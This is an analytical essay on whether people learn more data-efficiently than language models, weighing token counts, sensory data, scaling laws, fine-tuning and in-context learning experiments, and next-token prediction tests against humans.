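- Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is about how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.
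- Compute efficiency is about how little calculation it needs.
- Transfer is about how much learning one task helps with others.

A student who spends a year on one textbook and can then solve only the problems in it has used little data but a lot of time, and has learned almost nothing that transfers to other problems.

Most complaints about next-token training concern how much data it needs and how well what the model learns transfers, whereas developers have mainly tuned it to use compute efficiently. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that researchers have historically studied pre-training with limited compute and unlimited web text. Those researchers had little reason to use text sparingly.

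### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever's complaint is mainly about transfer. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he said that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first student, but more extreme. As an example of the result, he described a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing another, then brings back the first when someone asks it to fix the second.

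He thought evolution could explain why people learn vision and movement so well, since our ancestors needed them for millions of years, but probably not mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He concluded that people may have a better way of learning. He also suggested that people have a robust internal sense of how well they are doing, so a teenager learning to drive can correct mistakes without waiting for a final score. But he thought that giving models something similar would mostly make RL faster. He said he had ideas about the deeper principle behind how people learn but couldn't discuss them.

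The argument from recent skills is good but not decisive, because a new skill can use old abilities, as when someone learning geometry uses their sense of space. Sutskever's story of the two students describes the difference without explaining it, since he could only say that the second student has "it". His claim is an experienced researcher's judgement, and it predates the models that proved new theorems in 2026.

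### Patel's data comparison

Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), argues that models have improved mostly because developers gave them more and better data, and that it isn't clear they have become much better at learning from it. He treats RL as another way of producing data, namely the model's own successful answers. These are his comparisons:

| Skill | People | AI systems | Main assumption |
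|---|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million tokens by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | A person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour |
| Driving | About 20 hours of practice | 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's whole life | Sixteen years of physical experience count as driving data |
| Controlling a robot | Hours | Millions of hours of demonstrations, still too few for complex open-ended tasks | Operating a robot remotely is a comparable skill |

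The first figure is about right, since 18 years with 16 waking hours a day come to about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words at 2,000 words an hour. Patel calls the gap between this and a model's training data "close to a million fold", which is the top of his range. The gap would be about 50,000-fold with 10 trillion training tokens and 500,000-fold with 100 trillion.

However, this ratio only compares how much data each learner received. It would measure efficiency if both had learned the same skills, but they didn't. A frontier model has learned dozens of languages and a great deal of medicine, law and programming. Sutskever made the related point that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply.

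It is fairer to compare people with models trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters, and the difference is then much smaller. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) tested binding, the rules for which person a word such as "herself" can refer to. After about 10 million words, models did better than chance, as four-year-olds do. They then levelled off at about 75%, even with 100 million words of the same kind of text, whereas children reach 90% by the age of six.

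### Two sets of assumptions

The language estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, puts the speech that young children hear at 100,000 to 1 million words a month. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a child has heard 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13. Here is Patel's comparison again, with inputs chosen first to widen the gap and then to narrow it, at 1.3 tokens per word:

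| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Words a person receives | 100,000 a month for 18 years, or 22 million | 1 billion |
| The same in tokens | 28 million | 1.3 billion |
| Model's training text | 100 trillion tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Model's text divided by the person's | 3.6 million | 11,000 |

Estimates of how much more language models are trained on than children receive vary by a factor of about 300. The highest estimate is probably too high because it leaves out most of what an older child reads, but even the lowest puts the gap at four orders of magnitude.

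Counting what people see changes the result far more. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (Knoche, June 2026) starts from an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who assumed each fibre of the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second. On LeCun's figures, a 12-year-old has received about 170 times as much visual data as the text in a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Knoche lowers the rate to about 10 bits a second, counts the second eye as adding only 20%, and raises the training set to 40 trillion tokens. The child has then received about 300 terabytes, roughly four times the model's 80. Knoche also adjusts for how predictable text is, which raises the ratio to 15.

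People learn from thousands of times less data than models if only words are counted, but several times more if vision is included. Most visual data is repetitive, however, and Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes both object that blind and deaf people are as generally intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes adds that a fair count would include the images that models train on. Gwern makes a similar argument in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, but says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, while their fluid intelligence often remains normal. The volume of sensory data is therefore unlikely to explain human efficiency. Sensory experience could still help with particular words, since a child who has burned their tongue on soup already knows what "too hot" means.

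### Evolution, brain size and training methods

Knoche thinks most of the gap between people and models comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager starts driving lessons with 16 years of experience, while many AI systems start with random weights. In one experiment that Knoche describes, Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and other objects were no longer recognisable. People took less than two minutes to finish the original game but more than 20 to finish the altered version. Most such changes hardly affected an RL agent, because it had never relied on the objects' familiar appearance.

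Some of this prior knowledge could come from evolution, but the genome is far too small to hold a trained brain. Its roughly three billion base pairs hold 750 megabytes at two bits each, whereas Patel puts frontier models at terabytes. Patel and Knoche agree that evolution is more likely to have supplied the settings for learning, such as what a child finds rewarding or surprising. This would be an inductive bias that next-token training doesn't have.

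Byrnes replies that a gap remains even in a fair comparison, because nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it 18 years of varied experience in videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. Knoche accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing but expects them to resemble current ones, and gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing RL system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of real driving.

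Brain size is another candidate. Knoche estimates that the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the rumoured number of weights in one of the largest models, and larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. Patel answers with the scaling law from the Chinchilla study, which predicts the loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. When a developer has divided a compute budget optimally between weights and data, the second term, which depends on the number of weights, is 0.82 times the third, which depends on the amount of data, D. An infinitely large network would eliminate the second term, so the third could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes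 that size can't explain a gap of thousands or millions. By the same formula, 15 times as many weights would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about four.

That calculation assumes an optimal split, but many developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run. Kim and colleagues report that some now use 2,000 tokens per weight, 100 times the Chinchilla recommendation. For a model with 100 times the optimal data for its size, the formula allows a saving of about 140-fold. This is well short of 11,000, and infinite size is far beyond the model sizes used to fit the law.

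Better training methods can also reduce the data a model needs without changing the objective. Kim and colleagues trained models on just 200 million tokens of web text, which is Patel's figure for a human childhood. They repeated the text many times, penalised large weights up to 30 times as strongly as usual, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. *q0* (2026), which uses a different baseline, reports that making many passes over the same text reduces the data needed by a factor of about 12.9. Both methods train on next-token loss, so at least this much of the inefficiency comes from how developers use the objective.

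### Learning one more skill

Patel argues that a trained model doesn't pick up a new skill as easily as an educated adult, though it should if pre-training does for a model what evolution and childhood do for a person. An experienced programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. Patel writes that AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill, even one as narrow as producing polished Word files, and that in RL a model may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times.

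This argument is better than the one about childhood because it compares learners who already know a lot. But the number of examples companies buy is an upper limit on what a model needs, because they want reliable performance for millions of customers and may pay for far more examples than would teach the basic skill.

A more direct test is Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025). Learners had to memorise an invented ranking of five famous Americans by skill at chess. They saw statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and answered true or false. The final test added reversed statements ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln") and comparisons between people further apart. Three open models with about 70 billion weights learned the same statements, either through fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt:

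| Learner | Repetitions needed to pass 90% on the statements | Accuracy in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 86–90% |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 73–79% |
| Models with examples in the prompt | 2 | Better than fine-tuning, worse than people |

Fine-tuning took only 3.5 times as many repetitions as people needed. Models and people differed more in transfer. Fine-tuned models did no better than chance on reversed statements, whereas many of the people had worked out the whole ranking without being asked to and answered nearly every kind of question correctly. The models could match them when the prompt supplied such a ranking, but didn't construct one themselves. The human scores are somewhat inflated because Han and McClelland excluded 18 of the 72 participants for failing to learn the statements well enough.

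Frank found a related difference in how word learning changes with experience. In a model of vocabulary growth fitted to records of 1,841 children, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to the power κ. If κ were 1, doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. For example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" after a handful of exposures. For small GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the corresponding exponent was close to 1.

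Frank's result fits Patel's claim that people get better at learning in a way that models don't. It doesn't show that the training objective causes this difference, because children's memory and processing speed also improve between the ages of one and three, whereas a model's architecture stays the same. The result is also weak evidence about how current models learn from a prompt, because GPT-2 is so small.

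Later evidence has weakened Patel's reply most on learning inside the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In March 2026, according to The Decoder, every frontier model tested scored below 1%. Later that year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of up to 99.9%. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but it used computation much less efficiently than people do. That run cost about $17,300, while the electricity to power a human brain through a 90-minute session of about nine games would cost 0.6 cents.

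Those scores depended on software that let the model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. When the model had only the notes it chose to write down, its best score was 62.7%. The games are also closed worlds with fixed rules. Still, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* (Ou, 2026) reports a similar change on a complex board game, where three recent models were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

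Current models can sometimes learn a new task from as little experience as a person needs, if the task fits in the prompt. Learning through weight changes seems to take more repetitions and transfer less. This matters for skills that take months to learn, because what a model learns only from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it.

### People as next-token predictors

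People are worse than language models at predicting the next token, the task the models train on. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (*Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, 2024) asked 60 people to read random web pages one token at a time and guess what came next. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million weights beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and ended up no more accurate than the rest.

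Tokens are an awkward unit for people, and the gap between people and models shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. In a second experiment, instead of making a single guess, participants saw two possible next tokens and said how likely each was to be the real one. They again did worse than small models, though probably partly because people are bad at expressing their confidence as a percentage.

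A person can complete "The soup was too" sensibly by thinking of one good word, but to get a low loss, a model also has to know how often writers chose "salty", "cold" or "thick". Much of this knowledge has little to do with understanding the sentence. The results therefore make next-token loss a poor measure for comparing how well people and models understand text, because people understand it well despite a high loss, and a small model can have a lower loss while understanding much less. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that models may predict text better than people partly because they store more general knowledge.

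This also weakens Patel's use of the scaling law. The law relates the amount of text a model is trained on to its next-token loss, and people do worse on that measure than a model from 2019. Kim and colleagues got below 3.43 nats per token by averaging three models trained on 200 million tokens. A loss of 3.43 nats is roughly equivalent to choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. The 125-million-weight model that beat every participant scored about 29 on a similar measure. The comparison is rough because the texts and tokenisers differ, but it suggests that a model could predict text about as well as a person after reading about as much text as a person does. If people do learn far more efficiently than models, their advantage is in something other than next-token prediction.

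### What the human comparison can show

People learn language, mathematics and driving from much less text and practice than current models use, which is good evidence that a physical system can generalise better from less data. It is weaker evidence that such a system would need little computation because, as Sutskever acknowledged, neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

We can't attribute the gap to next-token training from this comparison, because children and models differ in too many other ways. Besides not learning by minimising next-token loss, children have a different architecture, see and touch what people are talking about, choose what to ask, and get answers. *Baby Scale* (2026) also concludes that the gap probably comes from a mixture of architecture, training and data.

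Experiments that train models on only as much language as a child encounters can separate these causes better. The BabyLM challenge is a competition of this kind, and according to *Once Upon a Time*, its most promising improvements have come from changes to architecture and to the training objective. This suggests that the objective accounts for some of the inefficiency. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) found that models trained on 100 million words or fewer still don't consistently reach human level on any syntax benchmark.
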